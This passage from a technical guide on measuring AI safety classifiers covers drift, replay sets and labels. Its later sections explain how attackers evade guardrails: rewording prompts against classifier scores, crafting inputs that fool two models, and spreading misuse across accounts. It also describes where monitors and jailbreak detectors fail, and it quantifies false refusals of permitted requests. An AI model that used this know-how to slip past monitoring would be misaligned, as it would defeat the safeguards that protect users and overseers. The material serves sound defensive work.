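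change in overall rate = Σ (change in share × average rate) + Σ (average share × change in rate)

Each average is the midpoint of the old and new values. Suppose the block rate for security requests also rises, from 0.95% to 1.15%. The overall rate is then 0.27%, an increase of 0.13 percentage points. The first sum is 0.10 points and the second is 0.03, so the change in mix accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. Economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to split differences between groups. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) cites it as a precedent for work on machine learning.

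A change in the mix of requests can also hide a problem. If security requests fell from 10% to 5% of traffic while their block rate doubled to 1.9%, the overall block rate would only go from 0.14% to 0.1425%, which would not trigger an alarm. The provider should therefore check the rates within its most important groups even when the overall rate is steady.

The same formula works for the false negative rate (FNR), but the shares must be shares of violations, which come from labels. In the earlier example, the layer missed 5% of plainly worded violations and 42.5% of disguised ones. If the disguised share rose from 40% to 60%, the FNR would rise from 20% to 27.5% even if the classifier did not change.

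The result depends on how the analyst groups the requests. Suppose half of the security requests are about log analysis, with a block rate of 0.1%, and half are about writing exploits, with a rate of 1.8%. If requests about writing exploits grow to 60% of security requests, the group's block rate rises from 0.95% to 1.12%. The formula would count this as a change in the layer's behaviour, although only the mix of requests within the group has changed. Finer groups reduce the problem, but each contains fewer blocks.

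Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a method that doesn't need ready-made groups. They train a second model to tell old cases from new ones. Cases that it cannot confidently assign to either period are common to both, and the method compares error rates directly only on those. It then splits a fall in performance into three parts. In their example, a model that predicts employment was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, but only 61% in Maryland. The gap could arise because:

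- Maryland has more of the people whom the model already found hard to predict.
- People with the same characteristics are more or less likely to have a job in Maryland.
- Maryland has people of kinds that the model rarely or never saw in training.

For a safety layer, the first part would cover a rise in exploit questions, and the third would cover questions about a product released last week. The second part is especially useful because Cai and colleagues hold the model fixed. If error rates change on the same kind of request, the right answer has changed, which suggests a change in the policy or the labeller. The method requires labels from both periods, so it suits blocked requests much better than allowed ones.

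### Replaying old requests

A replay set is a fixed collection of past requests that the provider scores again whenever the system changes. Scoring the same old requests with the old and new versions isolates the effect of the system. Scoring old and new requests with one version isolates the effect of the traffic. For the service above, with both changes, the four block rates would be:

| | Old version | New version |
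|---|---:|---:|
| Old requests (10% security) | 0.14% | 0.16% |
| New requests (20% security) | 0.23% | 0.27% |

The new version adds 0.02 points on old requests and 0.04 on new ones, for an average of 0.03. The new traffic adds 0.09 points under the old version and 0.11 under the new one, for an average of 0.10. These averages match the formula's results, but the analyst didn't have to divide the requests into groups.

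Replay is also much more sensitive than a comparison of two separate samples. Suppose the old version would block 140 of 100,000 old requests and the new one 160. If these counts came from two separate random samples, chance could easily explain the difference of 20, because its standard deviation would be about 17. But suppose replaying the same requests shows that 20 went from allowed to blocked and none went the other way. If changes in the two directions were equally likely, all 20 would go from allowed to blocked only about once in a million times. An expert can also read all 20 requests in an hour or so.

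This assumes that the system gives the same verdict each time on the same input, so the analyst should first replay the old version against itself. Shire and Kim did a similar check by running the same model weights on two types of graphics processor. The model's internal activity was identical at only one of 17 layers, yet the false positive rate (FPR) of their probes changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

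Besides the requests, the provider has to keep a working copy of the old version, the thresholds, and everything else the classifier read, such as earlier messages and files. If the classifier scores replies, the provider needs to run two replays. The first scores the stored replies again, which tests the classifier alone. The second scores fresh replies from the new model, which also captures changes in how the model answers.

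#### Detecting a shift from harmless prompts alone

Replay can reveal some changes without new labels. After a model update, Shire and Kim rescored stored harmless prompts and compared the mean and standard deviation of the scores with the earlier values. For example, if the scores were normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 would flag 1% of harmless prompts. If the mean rose to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.1 after the update, the threshold would be only 1.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated FPR would rise to 3.2%.

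In 156 test cases with a target FPR of 1%, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of those with smaller changes. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores cleared only 54% of the cases with smaller changes. The normal approximation is probably less reliable for a layer that blocks only 0.070% of permitted requests, so the provider should also count how many prompts in a large replay set cross the threshold.

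#### How replay sets go stale

Replay sets become less useful over time for two reasons. First, users' requests change. If a new topic causes many false blocks, a set collected before the topic existed will show no difference between versions. The provider can add a random sample of recent requests every month and keep an older core for long-term comparisons. Second, engineers may train the classifier on the replay set, and it will then do well on that set even if it does worse on live traffic. The provider should therefore keep part of the set away from them.

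Second, the labels reflect the policy when they were assigned. In the earlier case, the provider permits a topic that accounts for 300 of the running example's 800 correct blocks. Suppose it then releases a classifier that allows those 300 requests and otherwise behaves as before. Under the old labels, the new classifier appears to perform very badly, missing 500 of 1,000 violations (an FNR of 50%). If none of the 200 existing misses concern the topic, relabelling under the current policy leaves 700 violations, of which the classifier misses 200 (an FNR of 29%).

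The old classifier also has an FNR of 29% under the new policy, so the release did not increase misses. The rise from the 20% the provider reported earlier comes entirely from the policy change. This comparison requires relabelled old samples.

### When the model changes under the classifier

Some classifiers read another model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that model uses to represent text. Updating the model can disrupt these classifiers, as happened with Shire and Kim's probes. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They took 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and computed their embeddings with two small Qwen models. They trained a simple linear classifier on these embeddings and froze it, then altered the embeddings of the test comments to simulate model updates.

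The classifier's AUROC started between 85% and 90%. It fell by less than 5% when the noise parameter σ was below 0.01, but at a σ of 0.028 it fell to 49.75%, about the same as random guessing (50%). Yet the classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence, because random noise often pushes a score to the wrong side of the decision boundary without bringing it closer to the boundary. A provider that monitored only average confidence could easily overlook the drop in AUROC.

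However, the noise changed the embeddings much more than the paper states. The paper equates a σ of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1 degree. But σ is the size of the noise in each of 896 dimensions, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, compared with 1 for the embedding. That rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees. The paper also reports near-random results when it shifts all embeddings in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because such a shift moves all of a linear classifier's scores by about the same amount and should hardly affect their ranking.

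Tests with real updates show less damage. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and then changed the models in twelve ways. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54%. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the models still represented the relevant information but in a slightly different form. A fine-tuning release just before an alarm therefore gives an analyst much more reason for suspicion than a quantization release does.

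Even Duan's criteria would miss many failures, because they concern ranking and not the threshold. They would have flagged none of Shire and Kim's 18 main cases, including the ten in which the FPR at least doubled. In another of the 18, an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2, the FPR fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. AUROC barely moved. A chart of false blocks alone would show this update as a great improvement, so a replay set should include known violations as well as harmless requests.

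### Checking the labels: Pinterest's triage

When the alarm comes from labelled samples, the labels themselves may have changed. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues treat any unusual rise in measured violations as suspect until someone has investigated it, because labelling errors tend to inflate the rate when violations are rare. The triage works as follows:

1. The labelling model labels the same sampled posts again.
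2. Policy experts review the positives that have the most influence on the estimate.
3. If the experts find that the labeller is biased, the team measures its error rates again, corrects the estimate and recalculates the affected days.

The second step saves a lot of work. In the running example, one low-band miss can raise the estimate from 189 to 479 misses a day, and an expert can settle most of the question in minutes by reading that request.

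A model that consistently misreads the policy will repeat its mistakes when it relabels the same cases. Relabelling with the same model therefore mainly reveals inconsistent answers and, if the provider has kept the earlier labels, the effect of a model update. The expert review in the second step is the safeguard against consistent mistakes.

A sudden fall in the measured rate of missed violations deserves the same scrutiny as a sudden rise, because the safety layer also seems to improve when the labeller starts to overlook violations. To catch this, experts also need to review some requests that the labeller marked as permitted.

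Some widely viewed posts turn up as positives day after day. Pinterest's experts sort these by cause. Unclear policy leads to clearer policy and prompts, a new threat leads to changes in enforcement, and a labelling mistake leads to new gold-set examples. Pinterest can trace these cases quickly because it stores the sampled posts, weights, labels and reasons from every run.

The risk scores that guide the sampling can also change. When Pinterest updates the model that produces them, it runs the measurement with both the old and new scores. The two estimates should agree within their margins of error.

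To separate the effect of a new labeller from that of a new policy, the analyst should change one at a time. The same labeller can judge a few hundred old requests under both policy texts, and then the old and new labellers can judge those requests under one text. If a provider changes both on the same day and keeps no old version of either, it can't tell how much of a shift came from each.

### When accuracy has really changed

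If the earlier checks explain too little of the change, the remaining possibility is that the classifier is worse at judging the requests it now receives. A frozen classifier can become less accurate when people discuss new subjects, write differently or deliberately evade it.

Such a change is easy to misread, as Zhang and Ren's study of a self-harm detector at IBM shows. They trained the detector on Reddit posts, half from a forum about suicide and half from a forum for teenagers. They tested it on 20,000 entries from internal logs of language model use, which contained both prompts and replies.

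| | Reddit test set | Internal logs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 97.15% | 99.35% |
| Precision | 98.13% | 30.19% |
| FPR | 1.77% | 0.37% |
| FNR | 3.97% | 64.04% |

About 70% of the detector's flags on the logs were wrong, compared with 2% on Reddit, mainly because self-harm was much rarer in the logs. The published rates imply that only about 89 of the 20,000 log entries (0.4%) concerned self-harm, compared with about half of the Reddit posts. The higher share of wrong flags fits the paper's complaint about false refusals, but the false positive rate fell to about a fifth of its Reddit value. If the detector had kept its Reddit error rates, about 80% of its flags on the logs would have been wrong.

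The detector got worse by missing a larger share of cases. It missed about 57 of the 89, but at its Reddit error rate it would have missed three or four. Overall accuracy still rose because nearly all the entries were harmless. The true error rates may be even higher, since the benchmark included only entries on which all five annotators agreed.

Zhang and Ren tested one possible cause, machine-written style, by having a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. The FNR rose from 4% to 30%, while the FPR rose only from 1.77% to 1.87%. Style could therefore explain some of the misses, though the published examples show that the paraphrases also dropped parts of the posts. Zhang and Ren attribute the rest of the problem to the much wider range of subjects in the logs.

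They then retrained the detector with a third category of training examples, harmless log entries that the original had wrongly flagged. On the logs, precision rose to 82% and the FNR fell to 7%. The size of the drop in misses is surprising because the added examples were all harmless. The new examples also came from the same internal logs as the benchmark, so the gain might be smaller on another service.

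## Finding evasion in the logs

A request that evades the safety layer leaves almost the same record as a harmless one. It has a low score and the verdict "allow", and nobody complains, because the user got what they wanted. In the running example, 20 of the day's 200 missed violations are in the low-score band, among about 950,000 permitted requests. Some of the 20 may be deliberate evasion and others ordinary classifier mistakes, but a reviewer can't tell which from the scores.

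The surrounding records are more useful, because someone who gets through may have failed several times first, used other accounts, or fooled one classifier but not another. These patterns can also have harmless causes, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often they do. An analyst should therefore treat a match as a reason to read further.

### Retries after a block

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for users who submit several near-copies of a request the system has already denied. An analyst can do this by comparing each new request with the same account's recent blocked requests.

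In one of Leong's experiments, a language model reworded 30 harmful prompts 20 times each, using the DeBERTa classifier's score as feedback. Only one prompt got past the classifier. An attacker doing this would have left 580 blocked near-copies of the other 29 in a log.

Honest users also retry. In the running example, the layer blocks 800 violating requests and 700 permitted ones a day. If each comes from a different user and half of each group tries again, 47% of those who retry are honest, the same as the share of blocks that are wrong. A single retry therefore provides no evidence either way, but a long series of retries might. If 20% of the violators but only 4% of the honest users try five or more times, 160 of these 188 persistent users are violators, or 85%. These percentages are invented, and a provider would have to measure the real ones by labelling a random sample of retry sequences.

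Scores that fall from one attempt to the next may mean that the user is learning what the classifier reacts to. But an honest user who adds missing context also lowers the score, and then the classifier is working properly. Comparing the first score with the last doesn't help, because anyone who stops after getting through ends below the threshold, so it is better to look only at the blocked attempts. If rewording moves the score at random, four blocked scores will fall at every step in one sequence out of 24, so 240 sequences would include about ten by chance. A count of 40 would suggest that some users are adapting, but it wouldn't show which ones.

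The request that finally got through is usually the best evidence. If it asks for the same thing as the blocked requests and the policy permits it, the earlier blocks were probably mistakes. If it violates the policy, the safety layer missed a violation.

The same paper suggests tracking sudden changes in a session's purpose, such as a move from general questions to running code or requesting sensitive data. But a developer who reads about a tool and then uses it produces the same pattern.

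### Clusters just under the threshold

When people adjust a request until it passes, allowed requests can pile up just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and, judging by the neighbouring score ranges, about 100 requests a day should score between 0.78 and 0.80. If the log contains 150 for one day, the excess is about five standard deviations, too large to be chance.

Honest users who rephrase will contribute to the excess, since they also stop once they succeed. An app that sends the same text thousands of times could also cause it, and so could a classifier that tends to return certain values. Counting distinct texts and accounts corrects for the app's repeated messages. To check for the classifier effect, the analyst can see whether the cluster moved after a threshold change. If the threshold drops to 0.75 and the cluster soon moves to just below 0.75, users are probably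 reacting to the threshold. If the cluster stays where it was, it comes from the texts or the classifier.

This method can't find people who have learned to score far below the threshold.

### When two classifiers disagree

An input designed to fool one classifier may not fool another. Leong tested this with 100 harmful prompts that a program had altered to lower their DeBERTa scores. DeBERTa scored 49 of them as safe. Llama Guard 3, which the program had not targeted, then scored those 49 prompts too. An alarm went off if the two classifiers' scores for a prompt differed by more than they did on 95% of unaltered inputs.

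The alarm flagged 37 of the 49 altered texts (76%). It flagged only six when random text of the same length replaced the alterations, so it was not just responding to gibberish. Another small classifier flagged 46, and the two together flagged 48.

This alarm would produce mostly false leads. It goes off on 5% of unaltered inputs by design, which would be about 50,000 allowed requests a day in the running example, compared with 200 misses. GPT-4o mini, a general language model, did better, scoring 41 of the 49 altered prompts as harmful and only seven of 1,000 harmless ones. That would still mean about 7,000 false leads a day, so at most 3% of the leads would be real. It did worse in Spanish, where it caught 31 of the 49.

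Most disagreements have ordinary causes, which may include differences between the two classifiers' policies or one classifier handling a style of writing badly. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts in one of Leong's collections as unsafe. If DeBERTa were the second classifier, fiction writers would set off many of the alarms.

Attackers who have access to both models can defeat the check. Leong tested this on two versions of a larger DeBERTa model, using a program that had the weights of both. In 11 of 20 cases, both models ended up scoring the prompt as safe, but some of those prompts had low scores to begin with. Of the 13 prompts that both models had first scored as harmful, the program succeeded on six. These figures are not directly comparable with the 37 of 49, because the models and the measure of success differ.

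Knowing only that a second classifier exists seems to help attackers much less. In 28 comparisons where the second model initially scored the prompt as harmful, an attack on the first model alone also fooled the second only twice. A provider should therefore choose a second classifier whose weights attackers can't download. Even then, both classifiers may miss the same requests, as Karne's comparison of monitors found, and those requests will raise no alarm.

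### How attacks changed over ten months

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Their dataset has 3,900 attacks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. The harmless queries came from real chatbot users, but the timing of most of the attacks is simulated. About 3,000 of the attacks use 76 templates from a website where people voted on which jailbreaks worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten of these attacks, favouring templates that had many votes or were gaining votes quickly. They collected most of the remaining attacks from online forums and checked them by hand.

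A detector was trained on the first month of labelled data and then frozen. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed about 4% of attacks across the whole test period.

Another version of the detector classified each new week's prompts, added them to its training data as if its labels were correct, and retrained. With no human labels after the first month, it missed only 0.3% of attacks at the same false positive rate. A version that received correct human labels for every prompt did no better.

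Self-training needed a good initial detector and frequent updates. The next table shows the results at an FPR of 0.3% when the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month.

| Training after the first week | FNR |
|---|---:|
| None | 4.5% |
| Weekly, human labels | 0.2% |
| Weekly, own labels | 2.7% |
| Monthly, own labels | 4.4% |

The method worked because the attacks changed slowly enough that each week's attacks still resembled ones the detector recognised. That may not hold for a live safety layer. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it, and the people who wrote these jailbreaks in 2023 were trying to fool chatbots, not this detector. Someone targeting the detector would look for attacks that it confidently labels harmless. Self-training would then add those attacks to the training data as harmless examples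 and reinforce the mistake.

The 0.3% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a service with determined attackers, where a frozen detector might fail much faster than the rise to 5.5% suggests. The study also covers only single-message attacks that work with many different harmful requests.

### Searching for attacks by what they do

Piet and colleagues also built a search for new attacks that ignores what the prompt looks like and tests its effect on a model. It has four steps:

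1. A moderation classifier selects conversations in which the model gave a harmful reply.
2. A language model separates the harmful question from the rest of the prompt.
3. The system combines the rest of the prompt with ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a test model that normally refuses them.
4. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

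At a false positive rate of 1%, the search found 95.9% of the attacks that had produced a harmful reply. It found 81.5% of all attempts, because its first step discards failed attempts. The self-trained detector did better on these familiar attacks, missing 0.2% of them at the same false positive rate.

The search was much better than the self-trained detector at finding unfamiliar attacks. In two families of machine-generated attacks that were absent from the dataset, the search caught 51% and 79% of the attacks that produced harmful replies, while the detector caught 10% and 14%.

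It also found 75% of the harmful replies that the self-trained detector had missed. But the published percentages would fit just seven misses, four of which led to harmful replies, so this is weak evidence that the two methods complement each other. An FPR of 1% is also far too high for automatic action on live traffic.

#### A production system in 2026

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor runs behind its guardrail to look for new topics instead of testing prompts. The system converts each conversation to an embedding and measures its average distance from the ten most similar training examples. It keeps conversations that are further away than 99% of the training examples are from each other, then groups them by similarity. When a group reaches 30 conversations, people decide whether it is a new kind of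 harm, a harmless change in use or noise.

The minimum of 30 keeps the reviewers' workload down. If live traffic resembled the training data, about 1% of it would pass the distance test by chance, or 10,000 requests a day in the running example. But five requests from a careful attacker would be too few to form a group. Even Sangfor learns of new categories of harm mainly from customers, and its security team collects new jailbreak techniques from client feedback, its own tests, research papers and forums.

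Once people confirm a threat, the system generates training examples and retrains the guardrail, usually within 16 to 24 hours. From April to June 2026, it handled 14 of 15 new threats this way. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The company's staff co-wrote the paper. The system measures success on test sets for each threat, so the result doesn't show how many attacks still get through in live use.

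Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, a rival method that retrains only when an input looks abnormal. Two kinds of misinformation never triggered retraining because the text looked ordinary.

### From leads to an estimate

Suppose reviewers follow up leads for a week and confirm 90 evasions. The service had at least 90 that week, but could have had 100 or 1,000. If the provider then doubles the review team and the count rises to 150, evasion may not have increased. Likewise, a search that finds nothing may have used the wrong pattern.

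Measuring how common evasion is requires a probability sample of allowed traffic. For each missed violation in the sample, the labeller can record whether it looks deliberate, accidental or unclear. The weighted share of deliberate cases estimates how much of the FNR comes from evasion. The estimate is least precise in the low band, where the most successful evasion is likely to be, because a month of sampling finds only about two misses there.

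Leads can make the sample more precise. The analyst turns a pattern into a rule that software can apply to every allowed request, such as "closely resembles a request blocked on the same account within the past hour". The analyst then samples the matching requests as a separate band. The table shows how this might divide the running example's allowed traffic.

| Band | Allowed requests | Misses | Labels out of 5,000 |
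|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matches the rule | 2,000 | 60 | 323 |
| Low score | 949,000 | 10 | 2,916 |
| Middle score | 44,300 | 40 | 1,260 |
| High score | 3,200 | 90 | 501 |

With this design, the standard error on the 200 misses falls from 94 to about 75. The analyst still has to sample the requests that don't match, since they contain 140 of the misses. The analyst also has to choose the rule before sampling starts and keep it unchanged, because a rule fitted to known misses will look better on those cases than on new traffic.

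### Misuse spread over sessions and accounts

Some misuse can't be seen in any single request. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites the person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Among other questions, that person asked ChatGPT whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

Monitors can often recognise a harmful task that a user has split into harmless-looking steps if all the steps are in one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on simulated conversations of this kind. The monitors they propose, which judge the agent's actions, reached an AUROC of 0.95. But all the monitors were poor at raising their first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. This is a serious problem for blocking, but it matters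 less for reviewing logs because an analyst can read the whole conversation afterwards.

Brown and colleagues studied users who spread a task over separate conversations. They simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each, kept the 30 most suspicious requests from each user, and had a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller judge trained on similar attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False positives increased sharply when misusers mixed in many harmless requests. The method requires the provider to trace all of a person's requests to one account.

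#### When the same requests come from many accounts

People who misuse a model can avoid that kind of review by using several accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the largest published example. The company says that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account, as training data for their own models.

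Many of the prompts looked harmless on their own, such as a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The campaigns were detectable because tens of thousands of variations on the same prompts arrived across hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic also found shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Moonshot's accounts were harder to connect because they were of several types, and one reseller network mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

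Each of these clues can have an innocent explanation. Students may submit the same assignment on the same evening, a popular prompt may spread online, and a company may pay for hundreds of employees' accounts. Several independent clues together are much stronger evidence than similar text alone. Anthropic doesn't report how many innocent accounts it investigated, so the case shows that cross-account review can work but not how often it is wrong. The case also involved an enormous volume of requests, and someone who needs only a few harmful answers would leave far fewer similar requests to find.

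### The cost to honest users

Account reviews mostly affect honest people, because misusers are rare. Suppose a service has 50 misusers among 100,000 accounts, and its reviewing model has the AUROC of 0.86 that Brown and colleagues measured. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of honest accounts will catch about 21% of misusers. That would flag about 1,000 honest users and 11 misusers. Reading 30 requests from each of those honest users would expose 30,000 harmless requests, six times the daily sample of allowed traffic.

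Linking accounts also requires sensitive data, such as payment details and IP addresses, that isn't needed to measure error rates. A provider can limit the intrusion by keeping this data separate and joining it to the log only for a specific investigation. Reviewers can start with timing, scores and automated comparisons, and read the text only if several clues point to evasion. For customers with zero retention, there may be no text to read, which makes a wrong suspicion harder to correct.

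Users wrongly suspected of evasion can lose their accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million in the previous edition. Users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans, a success rate of about 4%.

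Overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans in early 2026, but, as with Meta's removals, appeals don't reliably show what share of bans were wrong. To measure that, a provider would have to review a random sample of all bans. The bans also cover much more than evasion. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated policy violations, accounts created from unsupported locations and breaches of the terms of service as reasons.

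## Changing thresholds and classifiers on the evidence

Once a provider has measured its error rates, it can move a threshold, change what happens to flagged requests or replace the classifier. A threshold change is the easiest to analyse, because the log already holds the scores of the requests it would affect.

### Blocking the high-score band

In the running example, 3,500 of the requests the layer allows each day score just below the blocking threshold, and 120 of them violate the policy. The table shows the effect of lowering the threshold to block this band, and then lowering it further to block the middle band too.

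| | Now | High band also blocked | Middle band also blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations caught per day | 800 | 920 | 980 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Wrong blocks per day | 700 | 4,080 | 49,020 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.07% | 0.41% | 4.9% |
| Precision | 53% | 18% | 2% |
| Extra wrong blocks per extra catch | | 28 | 749 |

Blocking the high band is worthwhile if a miss does more than 28 times as much harm as a wrong block. In general, blocking a group of requests pays when

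p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong block

where p is the share of the group that violates the policy.

The average of 28 harmless requests blocked per violation caught can be misleading, because violations are usually more common close to the threshold. Suppose the top 1,000 requests in the band contain 70 of the 120 missed violations. Blocking those 1,000 would stop about 13 harmless requests for each violation caught, while blocking the other 2,500 would stop 49. A provider that considers a missed violation 35 times as bad as a wrong block should therefore block only the top 1,000, even though the average for the whole band is below 35.

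The ratio is also an estimate. On a typical day, the score-band sample has 16 misses among its 480 high-band labels, which gives a 95% range of roughly 18 to 50 harmless requests per catch. A month of labels narrows the range to about 26 to 31, so it is better to wait until a month of labels is available unless the misses are dangerous.

### Refusal, fallback or review

Instead of refusing the requests in the band, the provider could send them to a weaker model or hold them for a human reviewer. The next table expresses all losses in wrong refusals. It assumes that wrongly sending a request to the weaker model counts as 0.2 of a wrong refusal, and that this model prevents 80% of the harm. It also assumes that each review counts as 0.3, including the user's wait, and that reviewers recognise 90% of violations.

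| Action on the high band | Daily cost | Misses prevented | Worthwhile if a miss costs more than |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuse | 3,380 | 120 | 28 |
| Fall back to a weaker model | 676 | 96 | 7 |
| Human review | 1,050 | 108 | 10 |

With these numbers, fallback is the best choice if one miss is as bad as 7 to 31 wrong refusals, review is best from 31 to 194, and refusal is best above 194. Review also takes about 117 hours of staff time a day, at two minutes for each of 3,500 requests.

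The harm from a wrong block also depends on what the user sees. People may rely on a worse answer if they don't know that a safeguard affected it. Anthropic told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" by hiding its safeguard on frontier model development.

The harm from a missed violation is harder to estimate. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little work they take to use and how easy they are to find. These criteria could help a provider set different thresholds for different harms.

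Anthropic faced a hard version of this trade-off in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The company said several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the added capability was small. But the US government had imposed export controls on the model after learning of the technique, which made the miss much more serious for Anthropic than the harm alone would suggest. The company didn't publish the increase in false positives, so outsiders can't calculate how many harmless requests the classifier blocks for each violation it catches.

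### When a lower threshold won't help

Some misses score too low for any reasonable threshold to catch. To catch the 20 misses in the example's low band, the provider would have to block all its traffic.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 36 harmful posts that the social network's automated moderation had missed. In 22 cases, the classifier had detected something harmful but scored it just below the threshold. The other 14 got through because no rule acted on the categories the classifier had detected. Adding a rule for those categories may cause fewer false blocks than lowering the threshold for everything. The researchers picked posts that resembled known harmful content, so the 22 to 14 split may not hold for all misses.

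A provider can also set many thresholds instead of one. The moderation system in *Case as Judge* (2026) compares new posts with a library of past cases, each with its own similarity threshold. Before adding a case, the system checks how its threshold affects the violations caught and the safe posts flagged. This allows finer control, but a rare kind of violation may have too few labels to set its threshold reliably.

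If the classifier scores violations and harmless requests alike, only a better classifier will reduce both kinds of error.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same traffic

In a shadow deployment, the new classifier scores live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions. Suppose the example service runs one for a day.

| | New version blocks | New version allows |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old version blocks | 1,300 | 200 |
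| Old version allows | 400 | 998,100 |

The two versions differ on 600 requests, and people label all of them. Of the 400 that only the new version blocks, 90 are violations. Of the 200 that only the old version blocks, 20 are violations. The new version therefore catches 70 more violations a day and makes 130 more wrong blocks. That is about two extra wrong blocks for each extra violation caught, which is far better than the 28 that the threshold change produces.

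If all 600 labels are right, they give the exact difference for that day. Labelling 5,000 allowed requests by score band would leave a standard error of 94 misses, which is larger than the difference.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turns this idea into a formal test. When two versions give the same verdict on a request, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates can't differ by more than the share of requests on which they disagree. If that share is below a chosen tolerance, the new version passes without any labels. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements until a sequential test gives a clear result.

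Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new classifiers for text, documents and images. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 56% of audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. When the versions disagreed on more than 1% of cases, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling a random sample of all traffic. In the main tests, the method detected 651 of 660 declines of at least 2 percentage points and raised no false alarms.

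A tolerance of 1 percentage point would be too loose for a safety layer. A new version that allowed everything would disagree with the old version in the example on only 0.15% of requests, so it would pass without anyone labelling any requests. The provider should test misses and wrong blocks separately, with tolerances set as daily counts, such as 20 extra misses a day.

The choice of which disagreements to label also must not depend on the outcome. Balachandran warns that adding a case because a user complained about it biases the result.

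### Why some agreements need labels too

The comparison gives the difference between the versions but not the error rate of either. The 998,100 requests that both versions allow contain 110 violations. If they contained 1,110, the new version would still catch 70 more than the old one, but its FNR would be 56.5% instead of 13%. Two versions trained on similar data are likely to miss many of the same violations, which never appear among the disagreements.

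Small declines can also add up. If the provider accepts up to 20 extra daily misses with each release, ten releases could double the example's 200 daily misses without any release failing its test. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that it occurred often under simple approval rules.

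Balachandran proposes dividing the permitted chance of error among all future releases. This limits false verdicts, but a series of correct verdicts can still each allow a small decline. A better protection is to compare every candidate with both the current version and a fixed early one, and to keep labelling a random sample of all allowed traffic.

### From shadow to full release

A shadow deployment exposes nobody to the new version's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues used one to test the production cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier published version, so its false positive rate was at most about 0.05%. The trial did not measure misses. To study those, the team had people attack the system, and they found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

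Shadow results also leave out what happens after a block. If the old version blocks a request, there is no reply for the new version to score. If only the new version would have blocked a request, the user continues uninterrupted, so nobody learns whether they would have rephrased, complained or left.

The next step is therefore to give the new version to a random share of accounts and increase that share in stages. The provider should assign accounts rather than single requests, because otherwise a blocked user could retry and reach the other version. At 1% of the example service's traffic, the new version would make about 17 blocks a day on average, compared with 15 for the old one. These counts are enough to detect a serious fault, such as a tenfold rise in blocks, but little else. At 50%, the expected daily counts are 850 and 750, a difference of about 2.5 standard deviations.

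### Feedback loops and reserved samples

Providers naturally use their logs to improve their classifiers, but the decisions in a log affect what it contains. This creates several feedback loops.

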